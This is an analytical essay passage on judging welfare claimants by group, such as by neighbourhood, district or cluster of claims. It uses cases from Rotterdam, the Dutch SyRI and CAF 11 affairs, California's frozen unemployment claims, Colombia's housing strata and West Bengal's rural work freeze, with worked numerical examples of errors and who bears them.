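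Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, called the plan a conspiracy and asked whether rations and pensions would be next. On 6 November, Singh said the voter number and biometrics had been added alongside Aadhaar, according to IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words over use* (2026). It is unclear whose payments he meant, since Business Today's *'Aadhaar card will no longer be the basis'* (2026) notes that no scheme under his ministry transfers money directly to an individual's bank account. By 16 November nobody had reported a formal order, according to Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026).

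Singh's complaint about Aadhaar has some basis. In 2015, Delhi had 128 Aadhaar numbers for every 100 adults. The authority that issues them blames migration and outdated census figures, but it has also been slow to deactivate the numbers of people who have died. The voter roll is a poor substitute because it leaves out children and non-citizens, and a recent revision removed about 130 million names. Many of those names presumably belonged to people who had died or moved, but Governance Now reports criticism that the revision also removed eligible voters. EAS Sarma, a former finance ministry official, told the magazine that replacing Aadhaar by ministerial statement would violate the Aadhaar Act, which parliament passed to deliver welfare.

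On 12 November, a group of retired officials and public figures asked Singh to assure them that nobody would lose benefits for being absent from the voter roll or because a fingerprint check had failed. The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (2026) reports that they also wanted alternative means of identification. The October rules already move toward this for one ministry's schemes, but Singh's proposal would move away from it. Suppose 5 percent of eligible people lack an Aadhaar number and 5 percent, independently, lack a voter card. One person in 400 would be unable to prove their identity if either document were enough, compared with about one in ten if the government required both.

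## Fraud flags on neighbourhoods and clusters of claims

Telangana's software flagged families because of records that were supposedly their own, but other systems flag people because of records about someone else, such as a neighbour or another client of the agent who filed their claim. A government can use a person's neighbourhood as one input to their fraud score, or screen only the people who live in certain districts. An office can also raise a cluster alert when several claims share an address, an agent, a bank account or an unusual pattern.

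### The neighbourhood as part of a personal score

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose some of them for investigation. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and neighbourhood, to give each person a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Investigations ranged from requests for documents such as bank statements to home visits in which investigators reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

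Like the satellite wealth maps, the model used a sequence of decision trees. It had 500, each sorting people by up to nine questions. How much living in a particular neighbourhood changed a person's score therefore depended on their other answers. The neighbourhood mattered most for people near the cutoff, where a small change in score could decide who got a visit.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and much of its training data, and tested the model by editing people's records. In one test they gave everyone the traits of an invented migrant worker who spoke poor Dutch and lived with three housemates in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70 percent of residents have a migrant background. More than 16 percent of the edited records scored above a threshold that 10 percent had crossed before. The test changed language and housing along with the district,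 so it does not show how much the district alone affected the scores.

Higher scores for one district could be justified if its residents broke the rules more often. Lighthouse Reports could not check this, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations. But the training data gives good reason to distrust what the model learned about places. Rotterdam found irregularities, including honest mistakes, in about 21 percent of cases when it investigated a random sample of recipients, compared with around 50 percent in the training data. Much of that data came from anonymous tips and "theme investigations", which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

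Suppose that 20 percent of recipients in each of two districts have broken a rule. In one district the city checks 100 people at random and finds 20 violations. In the other it checks 100 people named in tips and finds 50. A model trained on these results will treat an address in the second district as a sign of fraud, even though violations are equally common in both, because the city chose whom to check differently in each district. Checking more people at random in one district would not have this effect, since 200 random checks would find about 40 violations, which is still 20 percent.

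The model was also only 50 percent better than choosing people at random, according to the city's own evaluation. If random checks find irregularities in 21 percent of cases, the model would find them in about 32 percent, so roughly two in three investigations would have found nothing wrong.

Rotterdam had written code to test whether the residents of any district were over-represented among the high scorers, but confirmed that it had not used it. The city suspended the model in 2021 after other internal tests found bias that it could not remove. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists some of the inputs that the city dropped that year, including sex and several measures of Dutch proficiency. Dropping the language questions helps less if the model can still use the district, because knowing that someone lives in a district like Delfshaven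 provides much of the same information.

Critics also object that almost none of the 315 inputs had a direct causal link to fraud. This objection is stronger against a fraud flag than against a need score. A poverty formula can reasonably use a tin roof as a clue to low income, because a mistake only means misjudging what the owner can afford. But a neighbourhood's record is not evidence that a particular resident concealed a job.

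About a third of councils in Britain at one time used a cruder version of the same idea. They screened claims for help with rent and council tax using Risk-Based Verification, software that decides how much proof each applicant must provide. The version sold by the firm Xantura considered the applicant's age, sex, children and previous claims, along with a profile of the postcode, according to Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*. The Office for National Statistics drew up these profiles and gave them names such as "Ethnicity Central", "Multicultural Metropolitan" and "Hard-Pressed Living".

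The profiles describe averages. "Ethnicity Central", for example, indicates an area with many young adults, many residents from ethnic minorities and an above-average divorce rate. A couple in their sixties who have been married for forty years get the same label as everyone else in their postcode. Using that label to judge their claim is an ecological fallacy, although the other inputs may outweigh the label.

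The supplier kept the weights secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each profile raised or lowered a score. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against this kind of profiling, argues that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. That is plausible, but the profile names alone are not enough to show that the software treated ethnic minorities more harshly.

The consequences were milder than a suspended benefit. Applicants with low scores might only have to send copies of documents, while those with high scores had to produce originals and could expect phone calls or a home visit. But council officers could only raise scores, not lower them, so an officer who knew that a postcode had wrongly raised an applicant's score could not correct it. Even Telangana let officials overrule the software if they had evidence.

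### Screening only certain districts

A government can also judge people by their own records but examine only the records of people in selected places. The Dutch government did this with System Risk Indication (SyRI), which it used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's judgment striking down SyRI's legal basis, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), gives the fullest account of how the system worked.

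A group of public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax office and the benefit agencies, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project. A separate organisation would then link their files and replace names, addresses and identity numbers with codes. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits and health insurance.

The software compared the coded records with a list of risk indicators. Each indicator was worth points, with rarer ones worth more, and anyone whose total passed a cutoff became a potential hit. One example was a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance meant for married couples. The organisation decoded the potential hits and sent them to government analysts, who decided which people deserved a risk report. The participating bodies received these reports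 as a sign that someone was worth investigating, not as proof of fraud.

A SyRI risk report flagged one person for possible fraud, based on discrepancies in their records. Officials judged groups earlier, when they decided whose records to link. From 2015 the government launched five projects, most of them in named neighbourhoods, including Bloemhof, Hillesluis and the Afrikaander neighbourhood in Rotterdam, and Schalkwijk in Haarlem. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The same discrepancy could therefore lead to an investigation of someone in Hillesluis but not of someone in a neighbourhood that officials hadn't selected.

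The minister said neighbourhood projects were also meant to improve living conditions and offer care to people who avoided it. Concentrating inspectors where officials expect the most fraud can be a sensible use of a limited budget, but it is difficult to find out whether the officials were right.

Suppose two districts each have 300 false claims, and officials screen only one and find 200. Official records will show 200 frauds in that district and none in the other. If officials use those records to choose where to screen next year, they will choose the same district. The groups that sued the government made a similar argument, adding that the extra detections would stigmatise even residents without a risk report. Counting frauds per check, as the Rotterdam model in effect did, doesn't solve the problem, because the second district has no checks to count. Checking a small random sample of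 claims in both districts would solve it.

On 5 February 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The risk model and its indicators were secret, and the government had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a report about them. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology to do it. It also said that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

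This secrecy also prevented The Hague District Court from resolving the complaint about discrimination. The judges saw a risk that SyRI would connect suspicion with poverty or an immigrant background, but could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate. They did not find that SyRI over-targeted immigrants, although *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) gives this as the reason they ruled it unlawful. The ruling does not rule out a more transparent system that still screens district by district.

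### Claims that look suspicious only together

Some frauds are almost impossible to detect from a single claim. In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. A claim from a fake address can look ordinary until someone notices how many others came from the same place. When agents invent hours of childcare for their clients, one timesheet is similarly weak evidence, but many identical ones are hard to explain innocently.

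How strongly an alert suggests fraud depends on which feature the claims share. In the invented village, forty applicants had the same phone number because a shopkeeper had filled in their forms. A shared address may be a hostel or a large block of flats. It would be much harder to explain why forty unrelated families' benefits went into one bank account, though a charity might be managing their money. If software counts every shared feature equally, most of its alerts will be about people who needed help with a form.

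Suppose an alert covers a cluster of 200 claims, of which 20 percent are fraudulent, compared with 1 percent of all claims. The cluster's fraud rate is 20 times the overall rate, yet 160 of its claims are genuine. Suppose also that the office has an individual check that catches 80 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine ones.

| Response to the alert | False claims stopped | False claims still paid | Genuine claims stopped |
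|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Suspend every claim | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Check each claim and stop those that fail | 32 | 8 | 16 |

Suspending everyone stops eight more false claims than checking does, but it also stops 144 more genuine ones, which leaves 18 more families with genuine claims without money for each additional false claim stopped.

The figures also show why the alert is valuable. Among 200 ordinary claims, only two would be fraudulent. The check would flag one or two of these along with about 20 genuine claims, so only 7 percent of its flags would be right. In the cluster, the same check flags 32 false claims and 16 genuine ones, so 67 percent of its flags are right. More of them are right because the alert directs the check to a place where fraud is much more common. An office that refused to use any group evidence would have to bother far more honest people to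 catch the same number of frauds.

Real checks may be worse than this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scores everyone who receives housing benefit from a council and requires councils to review the highest-risk claims. A pilot found overpayments in 68 percent of high-risk claims, but Big Brother Watch reports that only 34 percent of the reviews since then have led to any change in payment. If flags in the example were right only 34 percent of the time, catching 32 false claims would also stop about 62 genuine ones, which is poor but still much better than stopping 160.

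Checks take time, and money paid to a criminal gang in the meantime is usually gone. This is the best argument for suspending a whole cluster until the checks are finished. Let *p* be the share of claims that are fraudulent, and let *h* be the harm of withholding a dollar from a genuine claimant for the duration of the check, compared with the harm of losing a dollar to fraud. Suspension is worthwhile when

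$$\frac{p}{1-p} > h$$

In the example, the left side is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suspending everyone makes sense only if a delayed dollar does less than a quarter of the harm of a stolen one. That might be true of a two-day delay with full back pay, but probably not of a two-month delay for a family with rent to pay. If 90 percent of the claims were fraudulent, the left side would be 9, and an immediate suspension would be easy to defend. An office therefore needs at least a rough estimate of *p* before it stops anyone's money, and it can get one by quickly checking a random sample of the cluster.

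### CAF 11: one agency and 302 parents

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in monthly advances from the benefits department of the tax administration. Many use childminders found through an agency. After the Bulgarian fraud, the tax administration set up a team called CAF to pursue "facilitators", the intermediaries who organise fraud. CAF 11 was one of its first cases and concerned a single childminding agency. The parents in this case came under suspicion through the agency's client list, although the department also had a self-learning model for selecting suspicious applications.

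According to *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), a report by the official advisory committee Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, investigators visited 16 childminders and looked at the files of about ten parents. They had grounds for concern, because they found missing contracts, childminders with no children present, and timesheets so uniform that some recorded care on 29 February in a non-leap year.

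Ten files were too few to show how many of the agency's other clients had done anything wrong, and the investigators had not chosen them at random. Even if five files in a random sample of ten had been fraudulent, the true share among the agency's clients could still have been anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths.

The department nevertheless decided to check all 302 parents in the case for the years 2012 to 2014. The alert should only have opened an inquiry, but the department stopped the current payments of 244 parents before it had received their evidence. Only four parents with a 2014 allowance kept it. The law let the department suspend an advance on suspicion, but only after weighing the circumstances of the individual case. The department's computer system made matters worse because it could end an allowance but not suspend one.

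The group's reputation influenced the individual checks that followed. Officials assumed that something was wrong with each file and that they only had to find it. If a reviewer found nothing, a senior colleague looked again, but nobody rechecked the faulted files with the same care. Suppose each reviewer wrongly faults 10 percent of good files and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Rechecking only the files that pass would raise the share of good files rejected to 19 percent, while rechecking only the files that fail would cut it to 1 percent.

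A parent who could not prove payment of every cost could lose the whole year's allowance. One mother received her letter in July 2014 and took her documents to the tax office six days later. In October the department told her she had not sufficiently shown that all the hours of care had been paid for, and it then reclaimed €7,111. Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen's *Omzien in verwondering 2* records that most of the CAF 11 parents eventually had their claims rejected and had to return the advances.

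An internal evaluation in early 2016 found no pattern in the reasons for these rejections. Officials had struggled to compare the documents of so many parents, so they had looked for grounds to reject each parent separately. The department had thus given up the one real advantage of a cluster alert, the chance to see what the claims have in common. It had closed its file on the agency in February 2015 without taking criminal action.

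Nobody has published a clear count of the honest parents, partly because the rules were so strict that an honest parent could easily break one. The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen found serious irregularities in some cases, such as childminders paying fees back to parents. The government later concluded that 22 of the 302 CAF 11 parents, about 7 percent, evidently had no right to compensation. This suggests that parents with a genuine claim greatly outnumbered the rest, although the figure is not a fraud rate.

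The suspicion may also have been out of date. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Pieter Omtzigt said that the warnings about the agency dated from 2011 and the problems had been solved by 2013. The municipal health service's inspection reports support this, since in 2013 it advised against any enforcement, though the investigators' visits had found newer problems. But a parent who joined in 2014 had no connection with whatever the agency did in 2011.

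CAF 11 was part of a wider pattern. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, describes a group-based approach in which officials accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents. A related project set out to close bad childminding agencies by stopping the allowances of parents with paperwork errors, so that the agencies would run out of income. The department also had a financial reason to find faults, since it had to recoup €25 million a year in extra funding for checks by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. By late 2019 the government had identified 170 CAF cases involving about 9,000 benefit recipients, according to a debate in the Tweede Kamer.

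### California's frozen unemployment claims

During the pandemic, identity thieves attacked unemployment insurance in the United States on an unprecedented scale. California's Employment Development Department reviewed its existing claims and judged about 3.5 million potentially fraudulent, according to CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California*. It had already disqualified nearly 2 million of these, and it suspended the other 1.4 million at the end of 2020. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reported that many people lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve.

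The department treated all these flagged claimants the same way, although they did not share an agency or a neighbourhood. It told 1.1 million of them to prove their identity, mostly to an online verification company, before it would pay them again.

More than 600,000 of those 1.1 million people (at least 55 percent) had legitimate claims and eventually got their accounts unfrozen after weeks without payment, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). At the programme's average benefit of $330 a week, the state withheld roughly $200 million from them each week of the freeze. Even if every other claim was false, the suspension would pass the test above only if withholding a dollar from these people did less than about 0.8 times as much harm as losing a dollar to fraud.

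Many of the unverified claims were probably not false. By 18 February 2021, about 409,000 people had verified their identities, 454,000 had never opened the email telling them to, and 71,000 had given up or failed, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Counting every claim still unverified on that date as fraud would have been wrong for at least 190,000 people who later proved their claims.

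The department counted claims as fraudulent when the worker failed to confirm their identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks this inflated the department's estimate of $1.3 billion in fraud against the state's regular programme. Many workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, and others had tried to send documents and given up in frustration. Silence is therefore weak evidence of fraud, as it was in Telangana, where most families whose ration cards the state had cancelled never applied for verification.

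British figures have the same problem. By 2022 a unit called the Risk Review Team had suspended 177,638 benefit claims and reinstated only 7,221, or 4 percent, Currie and Spring report. Organised gangs had committed much of the fraud during the pandemic, so the team may have been right about most of these claims. But the MP Kate Osamor told parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits had stopped while the team reviewed their claims. A claim could stay suspended because a gang had abandoned it or because a genuine claimant could not get through the review, so the reinstatement rate does not show how many claims were fraudulent.

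The great majority of California's unemployment fraud occurred in temporary federal programmes that lacked the basic safeguards of the state's regular unemployment insurance. With better checks at the start, the state would have had far fewer suspicious claims to freeze later.

Most American states have since moved in that direction and now verify identities as a core part of the claims process, either for all claimants or for claims selected by a risk model, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity Brief* (2026). The brief credits the states' vigilance with dramatically reducing payments to identity thieves. Checking people before the first payment still delays money for some genuine claimants, and those who cannot pass an online check face much the same problem as Indian pensioners with worn fingerprints. But it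 spares most people the sudden loss of an income they already relied on.

An identity check also cannot detect that an agent has invented the hours on a real person's claim. To find this fraud, an office still has to compare claims with one another, and then ask the agent about them before it stops paying the clients.

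## Who bears the errors when a whole group is judged

Two programmes with similar exclusion errors can leave out very different people. In the two-village example, paying everyone in A missed all 20 poor households in B, while the household test missed 18 poor households in A and 6 in B. Paying A had a slightly lower exclusion error rate, but the test gave poor households in both villages the same 30 percent risk of exclusion.

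That 30 percent is an average. Suppose 20 of the 80 poor households resemble the lorry driver's family, with a good house and a recent illness, and the test misses 15 of them but only 9 of the other 60. The total is still 24, but the risk of being missed is 75 percent for the first group and 15 percent for the second. A household test's errors are spread across different places but concentrated among people whose circumstances fit the formula badly.

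Repeating a programme makes the difference larger. If the test's errors were independent from year to year, a poor family would have a 2.7 percent chance of missing out three years in a row, compared with 100 percent for a poor family in B under an unchanged map. In practice, the sick lorry driver will still have a brick house next year, so the same formula will probably reject him again. Only random errors, such as a surveyor's mistake, are likely to change from year to year.

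Neighbours can make exclusion easier or harder to bear. Under the test, 70 percent of the poor households in B receive a grant, and some may lend to those that don't. If the government skips B, no grant money reaches the village, although its 80 better-off households may be able to help.

### How Colombia classifies homes

Colombia has judged people by their block for decades. Its housing strata rank homes from 1, the poorest, to 6, the richest, and utility companies use the ranking to set prices. Municipalities classify homes using a national method. In cities, surveyors walk the streets and record what they can see from outside, such as façades, pavements, garages and front gardens, without asking what the residents earn. A statistical procedure then assigns each side of a block to a stratum, which normally applies to every home there.

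The stratum is a group need score that can cost people money as well as help them. The law allows electricity discounts of up to 60 percent in stratum 1, 50 percent in stratum 2 and 15 percent in stratum 3, on a basic amount of consumption. Households in stratum 4 pay the full cost, and those in strata 5 and 6 pay a 20 percent surcharge that helps fund the discounts.

If the basic amount costs $20 a month to supply, a household in stratum 1 may pay $8 and one in stratum 5 pays $24. A caretaker who rents a room on an expensive street therefore pays three times as much as a shop owner who still lives in a poor neighbourhood. The lorry driver's family could face the same problem, because its stratum would depend on its brick house and the houses beside it.

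Far more of the errors are subsidies to homes outside the target group. Strata 1 to 3 contain the large majority of Colombian homes. If they contain 85 percent and the aim is to help the poorest 40 percent of households, at least 45 of every 85 subsidised homes (53 percent) are outside the target group. If the aim is to help the poorest 60 percent, the minimum falls to 29 percent.

### Who ends up with the discount

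A lower stratum makes a home cheaper to live in, so buyers should be willing to pay more for it. A $10 monthly discount that continues indefinitely is worth about $1,500 today at an interest rate of 8 percent. If buyers understand this, a house in a subsidised stratum will sell for about $1,500 more than an identical one without the discount, and the benefit will go to whoever owned it when the discount began.

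The economists Medina and Morales tested this idea in *Stratification and Public Utility Services in Colombia*, published by the country's central bank. They estimated how much each feature of a house adds to its price, and used the cutoffs between strata to separate the effect of the subsidy from the effect of the neighbourhood. The subsidies raised house prices by about as much as the future discounts were worth, and probably affected rents too. They concluded that the system helped poor people very little, if at all, and cost up to 0.7 percent of GDP a year.

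This result, which is from the 2000s, changes who appears to bear the errors. A poor tenant in stratum 2 may pass much of the discount to the landlord through higher rent, while a poor tenant in stratum 4 pays the full price for electricity but may get a slightly lower rent.

Owners whose block moves up a stratum get no such compensation. They lose the discount for as long as they stay, and buyers will offer less if they sell. Mayors adopt the classification by decree, so they have a reason to leave an outdated one in place.

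### A number that describes the neighbours

Baron (2026), in *Colombia's Estrato System*, describes how a number created for billing became a social label that affects people's opportunities and their sense of who they are. People who mention someone's stratum are usually making a claim about that person's class, which the surveyors never measured. In *The end of strata, the beginning of the Universal Income Registry*, Más Colombia opened its account of an earlier reform by asking readers whether they were tired of being treated according to their stratum.

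These journalists' accounts are good evidence that Colombians recognise the label, but weak evidence of how much harm it does. It is also hard to tell how far the strata have increased segregation, because rich and poor people live apart in many cities without strata. The subsidies give poor families a reason to stay where they are, since moving from stratum 2 to stratum 4 means losing the discount. But if rents fully reflect the discount, as the price study suggests they might, that reason largely disappears, and any remaining effect on segregation would have to come from the label.

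### Adding household income

Colombian governments have wanted to replace or supplement the strata for some time. *El RUI como herramienta de focalización de recursos* (Rodríguez Trujillo, 2024) presents the Universal Income Registry, which is also due to succeed Sisbén, as an alternative to an obsolete classification. Meanwhile the national statistics office, DANE, has kept working on the strata. Its *Fortalecimiento de la integración de la información geoespacial en el proceso estadístico* sets out a project for 2024 to 2027 that includes updating the methods.

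The government of President De la Espriella took up the question in its draft national development plan for 2026 to 2030, but news reports disagreed about what it had proposed. Pulzo's *Gobierno De la Espriella quiere eliminar estratos en Colombia* (2026) described a plan to abolish the strata and pay subsidies directly, using the income registry. Marín Lara (2026), in *Gobierno de De la Espriella busca cambiar los estratos*, reported that the government would update the strata and cross them with households' income and capacity to pay. Solis (2026), in *¿Quiénes podrían perder los subsidios de servicios públicos en Colombia?*, also described income as an addition to the strata. Marín Lara and Solis are probably closer, because even Pulzo's article lists updating the strata as the first task.

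The plan is still a draft. The planning department gave it to the National Planning Council, an advisory body, on 13 November 2026 (Realpe Iregui, 2026, *DNP entregó el libro de las Bases del PND 2026-2030*). Congress has not yet voted on it.

Whether income is added to the strata or replaces them matters a great deal to poor people on better-off blocks. Suppose a town has 800 homes in strata 1 to 3, 300 of them poor, and 200 homes in strata 4 to 6, 20 of them poor. An income registry identifies 80 percent of poor households and misclassifies 10 percent of the others as poor.

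| Rule for receiving the subsidy | Non-poor homes subsidised | Poor homes missed in strata 1–3 | Poor homes missed in strata 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum 1–3 | 500 | 0 | 20 |
| Stratum 1–3 and low recorded income | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Low recorded income only | 68 | 60 | 4 |

Both reforms remove most of the subsidies to better-off homes, but each also newly excludes 60 scattered poor families whose records are wrong or out of date. Requiring both a low stratum and a low income would help none of the 20 families already missed because of their address. Using income alone would reach 16 of them while giving only 18 more subsidies to homes that are not poor.

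### Stopping rural work in West Bengal

With the strata, a place's score sets the size of a discount. In the Indian state of West Bengal, the central government stopped a whole programme because it suspected wrongdoing there. Officials made this decision without an algorithm, but they applied the reasoning behind a cluster alert to a state of roughly 100 million people.

The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Between 5.1 and 8 million families in West Bengal used it each year from 2014–15 to 2021–22. The central government stopped the state's funds on 9 March 2022, saying the state had not complied with its directives.

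IAS Gyan's *Supreme Court directed Centre to resume MGNREGS in West Bengal*, a digest for civil service candidates, says central inspectors reported that officials had split large works into smaller ones to avoid scrutiny, passed off existing works as new, ignored tendering rules and kept poor records. The state government denied the allegations and called the freeze a political vendetta.

The freeze was based on findings from only 31 worksites, according to SuperKalam's *Reviving MGNREGA in West Bengal*, another exam-preparation digest. West Bengal has more than 3,000 village councils, so the inspectors visited worksites in at most about 1 percent of them. If they chose the sites by following up complaints, as inspectors often do, the findings would be a poor guide to the rest of the state. The Dutch benefits department similarly judged a whole group from about ten files in CAF 11.

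The mismatch between the accused and the punished was greater in West Bengal than in the CAF 11 case, where some parents had themselves filed faulty paperwork. A labourer who digs a pond does not divide the contract, run the tender or keep the accounts, so the people who lost work could not have committed most of the alleged irregularities.

Estimates of the harm vary, and some come from parties to the dispute. The MP Mitali Bag told parliament, in *Regarding need to release funds due to West Bengal under MGNREGS*, that work had stopped for nearly 5.9 million beneficiaries and that the central government owed the state more than 430 billion rupees (about $5 billion). SuperKalam puts the potential loss to rural workers at 40 to 60 billion rupees. That is about 5,000 to 12,000 rupees for each family that had used the scheme in a typical year.

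The case for stopping the money was that fraud would otherwise continue, and a short freeze might have forced the state to repair its records. Suppose a quarter of the spending was fraudulent. By the test for suspending a cluster of claims, a freeze would be justified only if withholding a rupee from an honest worker did less than a third as much harm as losing a rupee to fraud. That is hard to believe when the freeze lasted more than three years.

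### What the courts ordered

A farm workers' union, Paschim Banga Khet Mazdoor Samity, took the case to the Calcutta High Court. On 18 June 2025 the court ordered the central government to restart the scheme from 1 August. The judges said the Act did not allow anyone to put the scheme in "cold storage for eternity", according to Down To Earth's *Calcutta High Court directs Centre to resume MGNREGA work from August 1* (2025).

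The Pioneer's *Calcutta HC directs Centre to implement MGNREGA scheme in West Bengal* (2025) reported that the court allowed the inquiry to continue and let the government impose special conditions on West Bengal that it did not impose elsewhere. The whole state remained under suspicion, but the suspicion now justified closer checks instead of a loss of work.

The government appealed, and the scheme did not restart on 1 August. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on 27 October (LiveLaw, *Supreme Court Dismisses Centre's Plea Against High Court Direction To Resume MGNREGA*, 2025). The High Court then told both governments to resume the scheme "forthwith" (LiveLaw, *Calcutta High Court Directs Resumption Of MGNREGA Work In Bengal*).

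The June order applied only to future work, so it did not give families the days of work they were never offered in 2023. By contrast, an office that wrongly suspends a cash benefit can pay the arrears.

A restart also brings back obstacles for individual workers. According to SuperKalam, more than 4.3 million of the state's 25.6 million registered workers, about 17 percent, did not meet the requirements of the Aadhaar-based payment system in June 2025. After a restart, some of these workers, previously excluded along with the rest of the state, may have a payment problem that their neighbours do not.

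### Allotting money for work by state

In December 2025 parliament replaced the employment guarantee with the Viksit Bharat Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, which raises the guarantee to 125 days of work per rural household. Under the old Act, the central government paid the full wages for unskilled work, however many people asked for it. Under the new Act, it sets each state's allocation using "objective parameters" that it chooses. Most states must contribute 40 percent of the cost, and any state that spends more than its allocation pays the whole excess.

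Suppose a state's allocation and the state's own 40 percent share together cover 80 million days of work, but households ask for 100 million. The state pays for 32 million of the first 80 million days and all of the remaining 20 million. It used to pay none of the wage bill and now pays 52 percent. If it cannot afford this, its offices have a strong reason to discourage applicants, whatever each household is legally entitled to.

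An allocation is a group need score for a state, and an error in it affects everyone there who wants work. The work guarantee also applies only in rural areas that the central government has notified, so a second decision about places comes before any household can claim.

Under the old Act, money tended to go to states that were good at organising work, which were not always the poorest. An allocation formula that gave enough weight to poverty could correct this, but the law does not guarantee such a formula because it leaves the parameters to the central government's rules.

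### Resentment between neighbours

Judging households one at a time is not necessarily kinder, because families who are excluded can see which of their neighbours were paid.

*Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?* (Cameron and Shah, 2014) reports a link between badly targeted payments and crime in Indonesia. The link held for ineligible households that were paid, but not for eligible ones that were left out. This suggests that people resented payments to undeserving neighbours more than they resented missing out.

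Bad targeting was not randomly assigned to villages, so part of its association with crime could have another cause. A dishonest village head might both hand grants to friends and do little about theft. But cash transfers themselves do not seem to be the problem, since several studies elsewhere associate them with less crime.

More recent accounts from Indonesia describe the same resentment. Devpolicy Blog's *Who gets help and why* notes that local media have reported jealousy and protests over unfair distribution, along with payments to families who were not poor. These outlets have little reason to cover villages where payments went smoothly, so their reports do not show how common these problems are.

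Michelle Adato held focus groups in PROGRESA villages in Mexico for the International Food Policy Research Institute and published the results in 2000. Many residents did not understand why the programme had accepted some households and rejected others, because they saw everyone in the village as poor. Some of those left out resented it, and in some places they stopped joining in communal work, saying that the families receiving money should do it. Adato also heard about stronger ties among the women who took part in the programme.

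This kind of resentment matters more when selecting individual households adds little to selecting whole localities, as in the simulations of PROGRESA. A government could reasonably give up that small gain to avoid lasting quarrels in thousands of villages, though nobody has measured the gain and the quarrels on a common scale.

In *Selective inclusion in cash transfer programs*, a study of a cash transfer in Chad, Della Guardia, Lake and Schnitzer acknowledge that payments to poor households have sometimes benefited their neighbours too, but warn that selection can carry a stigma that divides a community. The selection method may also matter, since the Indonesian village meetings drew fewer complaints than the formula, though residents in Niger were satisfied with every method.

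### When paying everyone reduces stigma

Paying everyone in a poor village removes unequal treatment between neighbours, but it does not reduce the total number of pairs of households that are treated unequally. Suppose a government has 100 grants for two villages of 100 households each. If it gives 50 grants to each village, there are 2,500 pairs within each village where one household has a grant and the other doesn't, and another 5,000 such pairs across the two villages, which makes 10,000 in total. If it gives all 100 grants to one village, there are still 10,000 such pairs, all between the villages.

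Choosing whole places helps if people compare themselves mostly with others in their own village. They are likely to do so when the next village is a long walk away, but much less likely when it is across the road. In a Colombian city, for example, the boundary between two strata can run down the middle of a street.

It also helps if nearly everyone in the chosen place is poor. When 90 percent of a village's households are poor, a flat payment goes to few people whom their neighbours would consider undeserving. In a village where only 40 percent are poor, the owner of the rice mill gets the same payment as the lorry driver's family. Cameron and Shah's results suggest that this could also cause resentment, although people may mind less when the rule is "everyone who lives here" and nobody has claimed that the mill owner is poor.

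The name a government gives a payment may matter as much as who receives it. Colombia gives everyone on a block the same electricity discount, yet the strata carry a stigma because each home keeps a number that ranks it against every other home in the country, and people use that number for unrelated purposes. A one-off payment after a flood, or a school meal for every pupil in a district, does not attach a lasting rank to an address. A government could spare poor people embarrassment by paying whole villages without publishing a ranking of them, but residents would then find it harder to check why the next village was chosen and theirs was not.

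## Privacy of individuals and of groups

A government can keep its ranking of villages secret, but it has to collect data to make the ranking, and people can learn something about recipients from its payments. The systems differ in what data they collect and what outsiders could learn from them.

| System | Collects | Infers | Can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | Housing, assets, schooling, family members | Living standard | What a family owns, and whether it is probably poor |
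| Fingerprint check | Fingerprint, time and place of each purchase | Identity | Where and when someone collects food |
| Record matching | Jobs, vehicles, property and benefits from many databases | Undeclared income or assets | A profile of someone's life, perhaps with a stranger's car in it |
| Phone-based score | Who called whom, when and from where, and mobile payments | Living standard | Contacts, movements and habits |
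| Satellite poverty map | Images, and a sample survey | Average wealth of an area | Which settlements look poor |
| Cluster alert | Shared phone numbers, addresses or bank accounts | Possible fraud | Links between claimants |

Judging places usually takes less personal data than judging people, but this depends on how analysts build the map. The Sri Lankan map used mobile phone records, much the same data as Togo's phone scores. A ministry that uses such a map may see only averages, but somebody had to process individual records to produce them.

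Phone records are particularly sensitive. Even without the content of calls, they can reveal a person's religion, sexual orientation, political preferences and social contacts, according to research cited in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024).

### What a payment tells the neighbours

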